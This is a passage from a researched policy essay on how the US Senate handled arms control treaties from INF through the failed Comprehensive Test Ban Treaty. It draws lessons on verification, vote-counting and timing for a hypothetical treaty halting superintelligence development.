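Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. INF is the closest political match for 2027–2028, because a Republican president had to get it through a Senate that Democrats controlled. The Senate had 54 Democrats, so Reagan needed at least 13 of the 46 Republicans, and 42 voted yes.

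The terms made that easier. The Soviet Union agreed to eliminate more weapons than the United States and to accept unprecedented inspection methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty Goes to Senate on 17-2 Committee Vote*. The main objections to SALT II, about Soviet advantage and verification, were therefore weaker against INF. Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, although they had begun to leave that month. The terms of an AI halt would be harder to defend because the United States would be giving up a lead.

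Reagan's main opponents were in his own party. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican from North Carolina, prepared more than 30 changes to the treaty, and the Foreign Relations Committee rejected the ones he pressed. On the floor, Steve Symms of Idaho proposed postponing the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet Union was complying with the unratified SALT II. The Senate defeated the proposal 89 to 8, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570* (1988). An amendment from Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, on missile stages that looked like banned ones, lost 68 to 26. At least 19 of those 26 senators must have voted for the treaty four days later, since only five opposed it and two were absent. Byrd, still the Democratic leader, accused some Republicans of holding up a Republican president's treaty with "Mickey Mouse amendments", according to the Los Angeles Times'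 *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*.

Democrats caused a different difficulty by seeking a condition to stop presidents from reinterpreting the INF Treaty. Reagan's administration had reinterpreted the 1972 missile-defence treaty to allow more testing than many senators thought they had approved. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, objected that presidents would end up negotiating one treaty with a foreign power and another with the Senate. Howard Baker, Reagan's chief of staff, who had led the Senate Republicans during the SALT II fight, helped look for a compromise. The final wording dropped a direct reference to the Senate's constitutional role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. In his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1988), Reagan still doubted that parts of the resolution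 were constitutional, but he welcomed the vote and invited Byrd and Bob Dole, the Republican leader, to Moscow for the exchange of ratification documents.

Some senators were unsure whether the INF Treaty covered weapons that nobody had developed yet. A treaty halting work on superintelligence would probably reopen that argument, because it would be almost entirely about systems that do not exist.

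Timing gave Reagan a great advantage over Carter. The Senate voted on the INF Treaty two days before Reagan was due in Moscow, and as many as 90 senators had declared solid support before the vote. The few opponents could delay the treaty but had little hope of defeating it.

### The Threshold Test Ban and START I

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty stalled in the Senate in the 1970s and was approved in 1990 with the same 150-kiloton limit, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favourably with a reservation in February 1987, but it was still on the Senate's calendar in May 1988. Bush submitted a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 three months later. Republican presidents had also signed and submitted the original version, so their backing had not been enough.

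The new protocol allowed American inspectors at Soviet test sites to use the hydrodynamic method, which estimates the size of an explosion from the shock wave in the nearby ground. David Boren, the Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, published the committee's main conclusions in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance* (Boren, 1990). The committee found that the Soviet Union could test slightly above the 150-kiloton limit without the United States being certain of it. To go well above the limit, Soviet engineers might have to set off a 300-kiloton bomb in a huge underground cavity, which would take years to dig, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still risk discovery.

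Senators accepted imperfect verification because they thought the violations they might miss would not matter much. The committee had asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs which levels of cheating would be militarily significant, and the intelligence agencies used his answer when they assessed monitoring. Supporters of a halt treaty would need a similar answer for AI. If intelligence services could find a site with 10,000 advanced chips but might miss one with 1,000, someone would also have to say what a developer could do with 1,000.

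The committee also worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on American weapons programmes. It recommended a condition that would have barred the president from completing ratification until he certified that security had enough money and staff. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, promised Boren in a letter that the administration would do nothing under the treaty to endanger vulnerable programmes. Boren said he was personally satisfied and no longer thought the condition necessary. Bush had also kept a set of testing safeguards dating from 1987. The Joint Chiefs first proposed safeguards of this kind in 1963 to win over sceptics of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*.

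The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that verification changed senators' votes, but the Senate approved it ten months after the Berlin Wall fell. Some senators who would have distrusted its verification protocol in 1980 may have accepted it in 1990 because they were less afraid of the Soviet Union.

START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, cut long-range nuclear weapons instead of capping them at high levels. It required each side to reduce to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, over seven years, according to the Congressional Digest's *Arms Limitation Treaties Timeline*. The Soviet Union broke up before the Senate voted, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol taking on the Soviet obligations. The Senate voted 87 to 6 to end a filibuster by a few conservative Republicans, rejected an amendment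 to delay the treaty's effect by 83 to 16, and approved the treaty on 1 October 1992. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) lists five Republicans against it, along with Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, the Democrat who had also opposed INF.

That vote came a month before a presidential election. An approaching election had hurt SALT II, but it had no visible effect on this treaty, which 93 senators supported.

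### START II: a Democratic president and a Republican Senate

Bush signed START II in January 1993, less than three weeks before he left office. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Clinton needed three years to get it approved, longer than Bush had taken to negotiate it.

Republicans won the Senate in 1994, and Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to abolish three foreign-policy agencies, including the one responsible for arms control. In August 1995 the Senate voted 55 to 45 for cloture on his bill, five votes short. Helms held up much of the committee's other business until he and John Kerry, a Democrat on the committee, agreed on a smaller consolidation late that year. In December the committee approved START II by 18 to 0.

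According to Aviation Week's *Slow Start*, Republican leaders then delayed the final vote on START II to put pressure on Clinton, who had vetoed the annual defence bill. On 26 January 1996 the Senate passed a revised defence bill that Clinton had agreed to sign, and its next roll call was on the treaty. The Congressional Record (1996) shows that only Helms and three other Republicans voted no. Dole, by then the majority leader, had asked to skip the recorded vote, but Nunn objected.

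The eight conditions made several concessions to Republicans and required nothing of Russia. Under them, approving START II did not oblige the United States to accept any change to the 1972 missile-defence treaty or to pay for Russian reductions. The president had to certify within 90 days of ratification that American monitoring was good enough. In a separate list of declarations, senators called for missile defences and said they would consider significant limits on American armaments only as treaties. The declaration on arms limits would be awkward for a president who wanted to avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement on AI, although he could argue that an AI model is not an armament.

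START II never took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Russian parliament approved it in April 2000 but made its entry into force depend on the United States approving missile defence agreements, which it never did.

### How Clinton won the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Negotiations began under Reagan and finished under Bush, whose administration signed it in January 1993. Of the five treaties, it is the most like a halt treaty in one respect, because private companies owned many of the sites inspectors would need to visit. It was also the hardest to pass. Republicans held 55 seats, so Clinton needed 22 Republican votes even if all 45 Democrats voted for it.

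Clinton's first attempt to win approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention failed. The Senate had scheduled a vote for September 1996, during his re-election campaign against Dole, who had by then left the Senate. Conservatives raised so many objections that the White House withdrew the treaty on the day of the vote. When the new Congress met in January, the treaty was back in committee, and Helms was in no hurry to release it.

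Clinton and the Senate leaders got around Helms on 17 April 1997, when Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, won unanimous agreement to vote the following week. On 23 April the Senate discharged the Foreign Relations Committee, taking the treaty out of its hands without waiting for a report. A chairman can block a treaty only as long as the majority leader lets him. Two years later, Lott and Helms were on the same side in the fight over the Test Ban Treaty.

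The agreement needed unanimous consent, so Helms could have stopped it, and he seems to have gotten several things for letting it through. The same day, the Senate voted 53 to 44 to pass a Republican alternative bill on chemical and biological weapons. The resolution of ratification reached the floor with his preferred conditions already in it. The administration also announced that week that it would merge the arms control agency into the State Department, which Helms had wanted since 1995. The timing makes a trade look likely but does not prove one.

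Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, spent long evenings bargaining with Helms and other critics, according to The Spokesman-Review. They agreed on 28 conditions. The president had to report every year on the finances of the new inspection body, and no American intelligence could go to that body without certification, according to Vote Smart's *Chemical Weapons Convention bill*. To address fears about inspections at home, other conditions required inspectors to get a search warrant if an owner refused them entry on a challenge inspection, and barred samples taken in the United States from going to foreign laboratories. Senators would almost certainly want similar protection for AI companies' code and data.

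Five further conditions remained in dispute. Two would have kept the United States out until other countries joined, first Russia and then a group of states that included Iran, Syria and North Korea. The other three would have barred inspectors from certain countries, required the president to seek changes to the treaty's articles on sharing technology, and required a level of confidence in verification that intelligence agencies could not honestly promise. By prior arrangement, the Senate rejected the resolution by voice vote, immediately agreed to reconsider it, and then took up the disputed conditions. Supporters struck out all five. Each motion to strike needed only a simple majority, so 45 Democrats and six Republicans were enough.

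Most of those conditions would have killed the treaty while letting senators say they had voted for it. Fifty-six Democrats could remove similar conditions from a halt treaty without Republican votes, but they would have to leave enough of them in to keep the 11 Republicans needed for approval.

The outcome was in doubt until the last day. On 23 April the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that the tide seemed to have turned against the treaty. Opponents pointed out that North Korea had not signed it. Also on 23 April, Dole unexpectedly appeared with Clinton to endorse the treaty, after raising doubts about it as the Republican nominee the previous autumn. The retired generals Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf also supported it. Dole could now tell Republicans that the new conditions had met his concerns, which gave senators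 who had sided with him in September a respectable reason to change their minds.

On the morning of 24 April senators spent more than two hours in a closed session on the intelligence. Clinton sent Lott a letter promising to be "prepared to withdraw" if the treaty led to the spread of chemical weapons technology, as critics predicted it would. The Independent credited the letter with winning Lott's vote. Lott called it a close decision and said the country was "marginally better off" with the treaty. That night 29 Republicans voted for it and 26 against, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. The treaty would have failed if eight of the 29 had voted against it.

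Clinton conceded little in his letter, because the convention already lets any member leave on 90 days' notice. A president could offer the same assurance about a halt treaty, but it might persuade fewer senators. If a country is caught making nerve gas, the United States can leave the convention and still have time to respond, whereas leaving a halt treaty might not help if China had already secretly trained a far more capable AI.

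Clinton also had two advantages that sponsors of a halt treaty would probably lack. The convention was going to take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States joined, so a no vote could not stop it. And the main chemical manufacturers' association supported it, partly because companies in countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. AI companies would have much more to lose from a halt than chemical companies had from giving up weapons they did not sell.

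### Republican signatures or better verification?

Republican authorship does not explain why four Republicans opposed START II and 26 opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bush's administration signed both treaties in the same month, Clinton presented neither as his own achievement, and the Senate voted on them only 15 months apart. Tension with Russia had not risen much between the votes, but the treaties differed in how easily violations could be detected. Satellites and inspectors could count Russian missiles, while a chemical weapons programme could be hidden in an ordinary factory, possibly in a country that had never joined.

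The Threshold Test Ban supports the same conclusion, since a Republican president signed it but the Senate did not approve it until its verification improved. On the other hand, Helms and his allies also went through an election between the two later votes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention raised worries about international inspectors that had little to do with whether they could detect violations.

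Republican presidents had negotiated all five treaties, and that still mattered. Hollings was the only Democrat to vote against any of them, so Reagan and Bush could count on nearly every Democrat and needed only some Republicans. Carter, by contrast, had faced doubters in both parties. Clinton could also remind Republicans that the treaties came from their own party. Dole's office made the same point in 1996, when its *Senate Gives Approval to START II Treaty With Conditions* praised the treaty as Bush's work and a model of bipartisan policy.

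The two explanations are also hard to separate because Republican presidents insisted on inspections, in part to satisfy their own senators. None of the five treaties began with a Democratic president, so these votes cannot show whether a Democrat could have won as many Republican votes with the same text. Verification and falling tension probably mattered more than Republican authorship, which likely made it safer for a hesitant senator to vote yes. A Republican president who signed a halt treaty in 2027 would also have the advantage of Republican authorship, but he would still have to persuade senators that inspectors could catch a violation before it mattered.

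## The rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996–1999

Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which his own administration had negotiated, to the Senate in September 1997, five months after senators approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty two years later by a vote of 48 to 51. Four Republicans voted for it, compared with 29 for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

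### What the treaty bans

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", whatever its size, and has no end date. Earlier agreements had allowed underground tests, up to 150 kilotons under the Threshold Test Ban. The United States had observed a moratorium on testing since 1992, so the treaty would have made an existing policy permanent. Clinton was the first leader to sign it, in September 1996.

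To catch violations, the treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, and members can request an on-site inspection if they suspect cheating. It also sets an unusually demanding condition for taking effect. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, all 44 countries that had nuclear research or power reactors in 1996 must ratify it. The United States is one of them, so the treaty cannot take effect without American ratification. The rule protects each of the 44 from having to give up testing while a rival among them remains free to test, but it also gives each of them a veto. A halt treaty that began with the United States and China would depend on only those two governments.

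### Two years in committee

Jesse Helms, who still chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, did not want to take up the treaty. In January 1998 he told Clinton he would hold no hearings on it until the administration had submitted the 1997 changes to the missile-defence treaty and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. White House officials hoped that Russia's parliament would approve START II, which would let them send Helms the missile-defence changes and weaken his excuse, but the parliament did not act in time.

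Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of groups campaigning for the test ban, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that early in 1998 the administration collected endorsements from four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, then did little with them. It gave priority to enlarging NATO and appointed nobody to coordinate support for the treaty. In the first half of 1999 Clinton's impeachment trial, the air war against Yugoslavia and allegations of spying at the weapons laboratories took up most of Washington's attention.

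On 20 July 1999 all 45 Senate Democrats signed a letter calling for hearings and a vote on the treaty. Helms replied to Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, one of the treaty's strongest supporters, by suggesting that he write to the president and ask for the other two agreements. On 8 September Dorgan threatened to stay on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and hold up its business until Republicans agreed to a debate.

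### The count against the treaty

Dorgan did not know that Republicans had been counting votes against the treaty since the spring. Matthew Rees, a writer for the conservative Weekly Standard, told the Republican side in *The Right Thing for Our Country*, published in the Washington Examiner. In April Jon Kyl of Arizona learned of an international conference on the treaty planned for the autumn, and expected the White House to use it to launch a campaign for ratification. He recruited Paul Coverdell of Georgia, and in May the two met Helms and Trent Lott, the majority leader, who were both willing to help kill the treaty or keep it in committee.

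By June, Kyl and Coverdell had found as many as 30 Republicans opposed to the treaty. They also learned that, of the 17 Republicans facing re-election in 2000, all but James Jeffords of Vermont would be happy to see it defeated in 1999, so that it could not hurt their campaigns. After hearing this, Lott said for the first time that he might allow a vote.

Kyl and Coverdell spent the August recess preparing briefing books and recruiting former officials to speak against the treaty. In early September they told Lott that they had 34 votes, just enough to block the treaty. Lott and Helms wanted 40 before they would risk a debate, because Helms remembered how opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had weakened under pressure from the White House.

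The opponents' most useful expert was James Schlesinger, who had run the CIA, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. He quietly set out his objections at a lunch for Republican senators on 21 September, then briefed them in small groups. When Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate, wavered, he asked to see her alone, and their 30-minute meeting helped settle her opposition. Lott later said that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else. By the end of September, 44 Republicans had firmly committed to voting no, and Helms was ready to let the treaty out of his committee.

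Clinton was in a worse position than he realised. Even if every Democrat voted for the treaty, he needed 22 of the 55 senators outside his party. In June, 30 of them were opposed, so he needed 22 of the other 25. By early September only 21 were not opposed, so he could win only by changing opponents' minds.

### From Lott's offer to the vote

On 29 September Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, told Helms that he would propose a resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. Lott replied that there was no need, and that he would gladly schedule ten hours of debate and a vote within about a week. Democrats asked for more time, and on 1 October the Senate agreed unanimously to vote as early as 12 October. Rees puts the debate allowed at 22 hours, while the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton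 Vows to Continue Moratorium* puts it at 18.

The agreement let each party's leader offer only one amendment, which ruled out the kind of bargaining that had produced 28 conditions on the chemical weapons treaty.

Some Republicans thought that Democrats agreed to a vote because they did not know how many votes Kyl held. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said he had expected open-minded Republicans to work on revisions, as they had in 1997. Democrats also feared that without a vote in 1999 the treaty would wait until at least 2001. Biden asked whether it was better "to die with no one knowing who shot you" or to let the world see who had done it.

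The committees held three days of hearings, only one of them in Foreign Relations. Clinton's spokesman pointed out that the INF Treaty had received 23 days of hearings in that committee and START I had received 19. When the White House announced that 32 Nobel laureates in physics supported the test ban, Kyl answered with six former defence secretaries who opposed it. Clinton's defence secretary, William Cohen, argued for the treaty, and Helms read out statements Cohen had made against a test ban as a Republican senator. On 7 October Richard Lugar of Indiana, the Republican who had most reliably supported the administration on foreign policy, announced that he would vote no. Slade Gorton, a Republican from Washington State, called Lugar's announcement "fatal".

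Supporters now tried to postpone the vote they had demanded. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking for a delay. In return, Lott wanted Clinton to request the delay himself and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton requested the delay in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise. Daschle then pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", by which he chiefly meant new nuclear tests in South Asia.

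Lott seemed interested, but changing the schedule required the consent of every senator, and Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe of Oklahoma and Bob Smith of New Hampshire refused. Kyl was also circulating a legal argument by Douglas Feith, a Washington lawyer who had worked in Reagan's Pentagon. Feith argued that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a country from defeating the purpose of a treaty it has signed while ratification is pending, so postponement would keep the United States bound not to test even though the Senate had never agreed.

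Opponents of a halt treaty would probably revive Feith's argument. Once a president had signed the treaty, they could say that leaving it in committee let him apply it without their approval, and that only a vote would end the obligation. Supporters who lack the votes usually think delay is safe, but in 1999 the test ban's most determined opponents saw delay as a defeat for their own side.

The Democrats' last procedural option was to take the treaty off the floor by a simple majority vote. They needed only six of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter. But Lott treated the vote as a test of loyalty, and Democrats lost 55 to 45. Even the four Republicans who supported the treaty voted with him.

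On 13 October the Senate rejected the resolution of ratification by 48 to 51, as recorded in Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*. The four Republicans in favour were Jeffords, John Chafee of Rhode Island, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. Fifty Republicans voted no, as did Bob Smith, who had left the party to sit as an independent. Robert Byrd, who had led the Democrats during the SALT II fight and objected to the rushed procedure this time, voted "present". With 99 votes cast, the treaty needed 66 and fell 18 short. (The usual figure, 19, counts from 67.)

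### Could monitors detect a small test?

Neither side claimed that the monitoring network would detect every test. Harry Reid of Nevada, a Democrat speaking for the treaty, conceded the day before the vote that monitors might miss very small tests, as well as larger "decoupled" ones, in which a country sets off a bomb in an underground cavity to muffle the shock wave (Congressional Record, 1999). He added that a country could explode a device in the ocean and nobody could prove who had done it. Reid still thought the treaty well worth having, because it would be very hard to build a new arsenal using such tests.

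The argument was therefore about how much a country could gain by cheating with tests too small to detect. On 6 October Cohen, Joint Chiefs chairman General Hugh Shelton and Shelton's predecessor, General John Shalikashvili, told the Armed Services Committee that such tests would have no military significance. The Senate had accepted imperfect monitoring of the Threshold Test Ban in 1990 on the same reasoning. The next day Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, disagreed. He thought that tests below one kiloton could be useful for certain kinds of weapon and that monitors would probably never be able to identify them.

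Kimball replied that the international network, American intelligence and civilian seismologists together could monitor tests as small as one ton of TNT equivalent. He was an advocate, and the figure probably holds only in well-monitored places. More importantly, he argued that an explosion below a few hundred tons cannot show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the kind in modern arsenals, will work. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had also concluded that a country would learn little from the smallest tests about how to build a new type of weapon.

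Robinson and Kimball could both have been right, because Robinson was talking about certain designs and Kimball about thermonuclear ones. But for a senator with a few days to decide, the argument that undetected violations were "probably harmless" was harder to defend for a total ban than it had been for the 150-kiloton limit. A country that slightly exceeded the Threshold Test Ban's limit gained little over what it was already allowed. Under a total ban, every nuclear explosion is a violation, and explosions below some size will always be undetectable.

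The draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues has both kinds of limit. Its ceiling on training computation is like the 150-kiloton cap, since a developer who slightly exceeded it would gain slightly more than one who stayed under. Its prohibition on certain research is closer to the test ban. A few scientists could break the treaty by working privately on a better training method, and inspectors would probably never find them. Senators would ask how much those scientists could achieve, and there is not yet an answer equivalent to JASON's.

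### Keeping the arsenal reliable without tests

Republicans doubted that the United States could remain sure of its aging nuclear warheads if it could never explode one. The administration relied on the stockpile stewardship programme, which cost about $4.5 billion a year. Under it, scientists inspected and repaired warheads, simulated explosions on computers and ran "subcritical" tests, which used nuclear material but stopped short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Schlesinger testified that the programme would not be fully working for another ten years and that confidence in the arsenal would decline in the meantime. He objected in particular to the ban being permanent.

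Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. It found that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after entering service, to deal with ageing or faults, and that in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. Kimball answered with a 1996 study by all three weapons laboratories, which had recorded some 830 defects between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1% of them, and technicians had found the rest by taking sample warheads apart. Of 387 tests since 1970, only one had detected a flaw caused by ageing.

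The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they seem, because one counts designs and the other counts individual defects, most of them presumably minor. Kimball had the better evidence on how to find problems. Opponents had a stronger point about repairs, since a technician who finds a fault still has to know that the replacement will work. The physicist Richard Garwin testified that if the laboratories remanufactured parts to the original specifications, the warheads would be "as good as the day they were first made", and that the laboratories could repeat this any number of times. This held only if nobody changed the design, and Kimball complained that the laboratories wanted to change it.

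The laboratory directors were the most important witnesses, and both sides could use what they said. John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore and Robinson had endorsed the treaty in 1998. On 7 October 1999 they told the Armed Services Committee that the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the programme's success. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and adopted Clinton's safeguards. The next day they said in a joint statement that they were confident the programme could maintain the deterrent without testing.

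Opponents were already quoting the first day's testimony on the Senate floor. Kimball suspected the directors of stressing the difficulties because they wanted larger budgets. They may also have stressed them because scientists generally do so when asked for a guarantee.

In Senate hearings on a halt treaty, the executives and scientists who run the leading AI laboratories would be similar witnesses. Some might support it, but they would also have strong interests of their own. If they said that nobody could guarantee the treaty's success, they would be right, and opponents could easily quote them against it.

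Clinton's six safeguards answered many of these worries. They committed the government to the stewardship programme, modern laboratories, better monitoring and intelligence, and keeping the ability to resume testing. Under the last safeguard, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. Clinton had announced all six in August 1995, before the negotiations ended, so they were four years old when Democrats used their one amendment to add them to the resolution of ratification. In 1997 Dole and Lott could point to concessions that Republicans had won, but in 1999 no Republican could claim to have won the safeguards, which may be why they brought in so few votes.

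### Why popular support did not help

Polls in 1999 found that 70% to 80% of Americans favoured the treaty. By Kimball's count, newspapers had published more than 120 editorials for it since 1997 and fewer than ten against. SALT II had also been popular until opponents had several months to attack it. The test ban never faced such a campaign, but its popularity hardly mattered because the public had only 12 days' notice of the vote.

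Few voters cared much about the treaty. At a press conference the morning after the vote, published in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, the panellist Steinbruner said that Americans had "gone to sleep" on nuclear weapons because they no longer saw them as an immediate danger. Kyl's allies also responded to the polls. The 16 Republicans who wanted to dispose of the treaty before 2000 were worried that it might become a popular cause during an election campaign.

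Conservative activists did care about the treaty. Lott had angered them in 1997 by voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he told Democrats that he would not go through that again. A Republican senator therefore had to weigh a large majority that would probably forget his vote against a smaller group of activists who would remember it and who were important in his party's primaries.

John Isaacs, a longtime arms control lobbyist, said at the same press conference that he hoped to make senators "pay a price" for opposing what he said were 80% of their constituents. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate, made the test ban the subject of his first television advertisement. Other issues decided the 2000 election. The test ban suggests that, even with strong polls, supporters of a halt treaty would need to know how many people would vote on the question, which approval polls do not measure.

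### Four explanations

Many Republicans thought the treaty deserved to lose. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* pointed out that Lugar, Domenici, Olympia Snowe and Thad Cochran, none of them isolationists, all voted no. Robert Kagan, a foreign-policy writer, argued in the Washington Examiner's *The Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* that the treaty would have weakened confidence in America's weapons without similarly restraining other nuclear powers. He quoted Richard Perle, a former Reagan official, who compared it to police and criminals agreeing to the same limits.

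Many of the objections were sincere. Domenici, Lugar, Ted Stevens and John Warner had all voted for the chemical weapons treaty two years earlier, also under Clinton, so they were not opposing him by reflex. Between June and the end of September, the number of committed opponents rose from about 30 to 44, while Schlesinger and others were making a technical case. But the first 30 had made up their minds before any full hearing, and Lugar admitted that many senators knew little about the treaty. Most of them seem to have relied on the judgement of people they trusted.

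The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arms Control to Suit a New World* gave a different version of this explanation, arguing that the end of the Cold War had changed the nature of arms control. That change cannot fully explain the treaty's rejection, since the Senate approved START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention several years after the Cold War ended.

Democrats blamed partisanship. Isaacs thought the final fortnight was at least three parts politics to one part substance, and that Republicans despised Clinton enough to damage the country to damage him. The timing fits, because the impeachment came between the two treaties, and Helms brought up Monica Lewinsky in his speech just before the vote. Yet hostility to Clinton does not explain why 24 Republicans asked to spare him the defeat. They wanted a delay and had the votes to get it, but gave it up on the procedural motion to avoid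 embarrassing Lott. Party loyalty explains why the Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October instead of shelving it, but it explains less well why so few Republicans supported the treaty in the first place.

People who agreed on little else blamed the White House. Michael Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society, wrote that the White House had avoided courting Warner, Domenici and Lugar for over two years. The Ashbrook Center contrasted Clinton's efforts with those of Woodrow Wilson, who had ruined his health campaigning for the Treaty of Versailles. Coverdell said a deal might have been possible if Clinton had called Lott a week before the vote instead of two hours before. Rodman (1999), a former Republican official writing in National Review, blamed the treaty's defeat on the collapse of Clinton's whole foreign policy, a charge too general to test.

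The count supports the narrower complaint. At least 14 Republicans joined the opposition over the summer, when only the treaty's opponents were seriously trying to persuade them. Some might have supported the treaty if the administration had reached them first, as it had reached many Republicans on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it would have had to start by early 1999, with no hearings to work from, and nobody can show that the 22 Republicans needed for approval were ever open to voting for the treaty.

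Forty-four Republicans had committed themselves to opposing the treaty before Lott made his offer, and the debate added only seven more. More time would have helped only if at least 11 of the 44 had gone back on their word. Clinton blamed the schedule, complaining that opponents had refused to hold a hearing for two years and then demanded a decision in a week. Isaacs thought six weeks might have been enough to win, and another panellist thought months of hearings in three committees might have done it, but both underestimated the problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms-control world upended* (1999) called the push for a vote without enough support a serious miscalculation. The Democrats had miscalculated too, since Dorgan and Biden had demanded the vote without finding out what Kyl was doing.

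Neglect and sincere doubts probably kept the treaty from winning a two-thirds majority, while party discipline and the schedule led the Senate to reject it rather than leave it stalled. If Democrats held 56 seats in 2027, they would choose both the majority leader and the committee chairman, so Republicans could not force an early vote as Lott did. Republicans could still line up enough votes to block a treaty, as Kyl did in the summer of 1999, but they would need 34 of their 44 senators. Sponsors who waited until the signing to start counting votes would risk finding that they had already lost too many.

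### The treaty since 1999

On the night of the vote, Clinton promised that the United States would eventually ratify the treaty, according to the government's news service, International Information Programs. He also kept the moratorium on nuclear testing. When his secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, told foreign governments that the United States would still act as a signatory, Lott and Helms replied that the Senate's vote had released it from any duty to do so. In practice, the president decided whether the country would keep acting as one. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee when that Congress ended, and the Senate has not voted on it since.

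Terry Deibel wrote in *The Death of a Treaty*, in Foreign Affairs, that the defeat might prove "a turning point in American statecraft if not in world politics" (quoted in Graham and Hafemeister 2021). Isaacs was more hopeful at the 1999 press conference and predicted that the treaty could "easily sail through" the Senate if George W. Bush became president and wanted it. But Bush's administration opposed ratification, kept the moratorium, and repeated in 2007 that it would not seek the Senate's approval (Nagan and Slemmens 2010).

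Most other countries joined the treaty without the United States. By September 2026 it had 179 parties, but ratifications from nine of the 44 required countries were still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Countries have nevertheless carried out fewer than 12 test explosions in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 in the half-century before.

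That restraint came into question on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), arms control podcast hosts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it has many ways to do so without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Trump also accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. Experts whom Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full explosions, other countries would follow and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge.

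In early September 2026 UN officials were still warning of a possible return to nuclear testing. A month later the United States was working on the old problem of verification. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help American monitors recognise decoupled tests, in which the explosion is muffled. Reid had conceded that such tests might go unnoticed, and China is now alleged to be conducting them in secret.

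## The Law of the Sea Convention, 1982–2026: never put to a Senate vote

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for shipping, fishing, drilling, research and pollution across the world's oceans. Although it is not an arms control treaty, it is relevant to an AI halt because it created an international authority with power over a private industry, deep-sea mining, and senators who opposed the convention cited that authority as one of their main reasons.

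Presidents of both parties, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the oil industry, environmental groups and the US Chamber of Commerce have all asked the Senate to approve the Law of the Sea Convention. The Foreign Relations Committee has recommended it twice, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

### The Seabed Authority and Reagan's refusal

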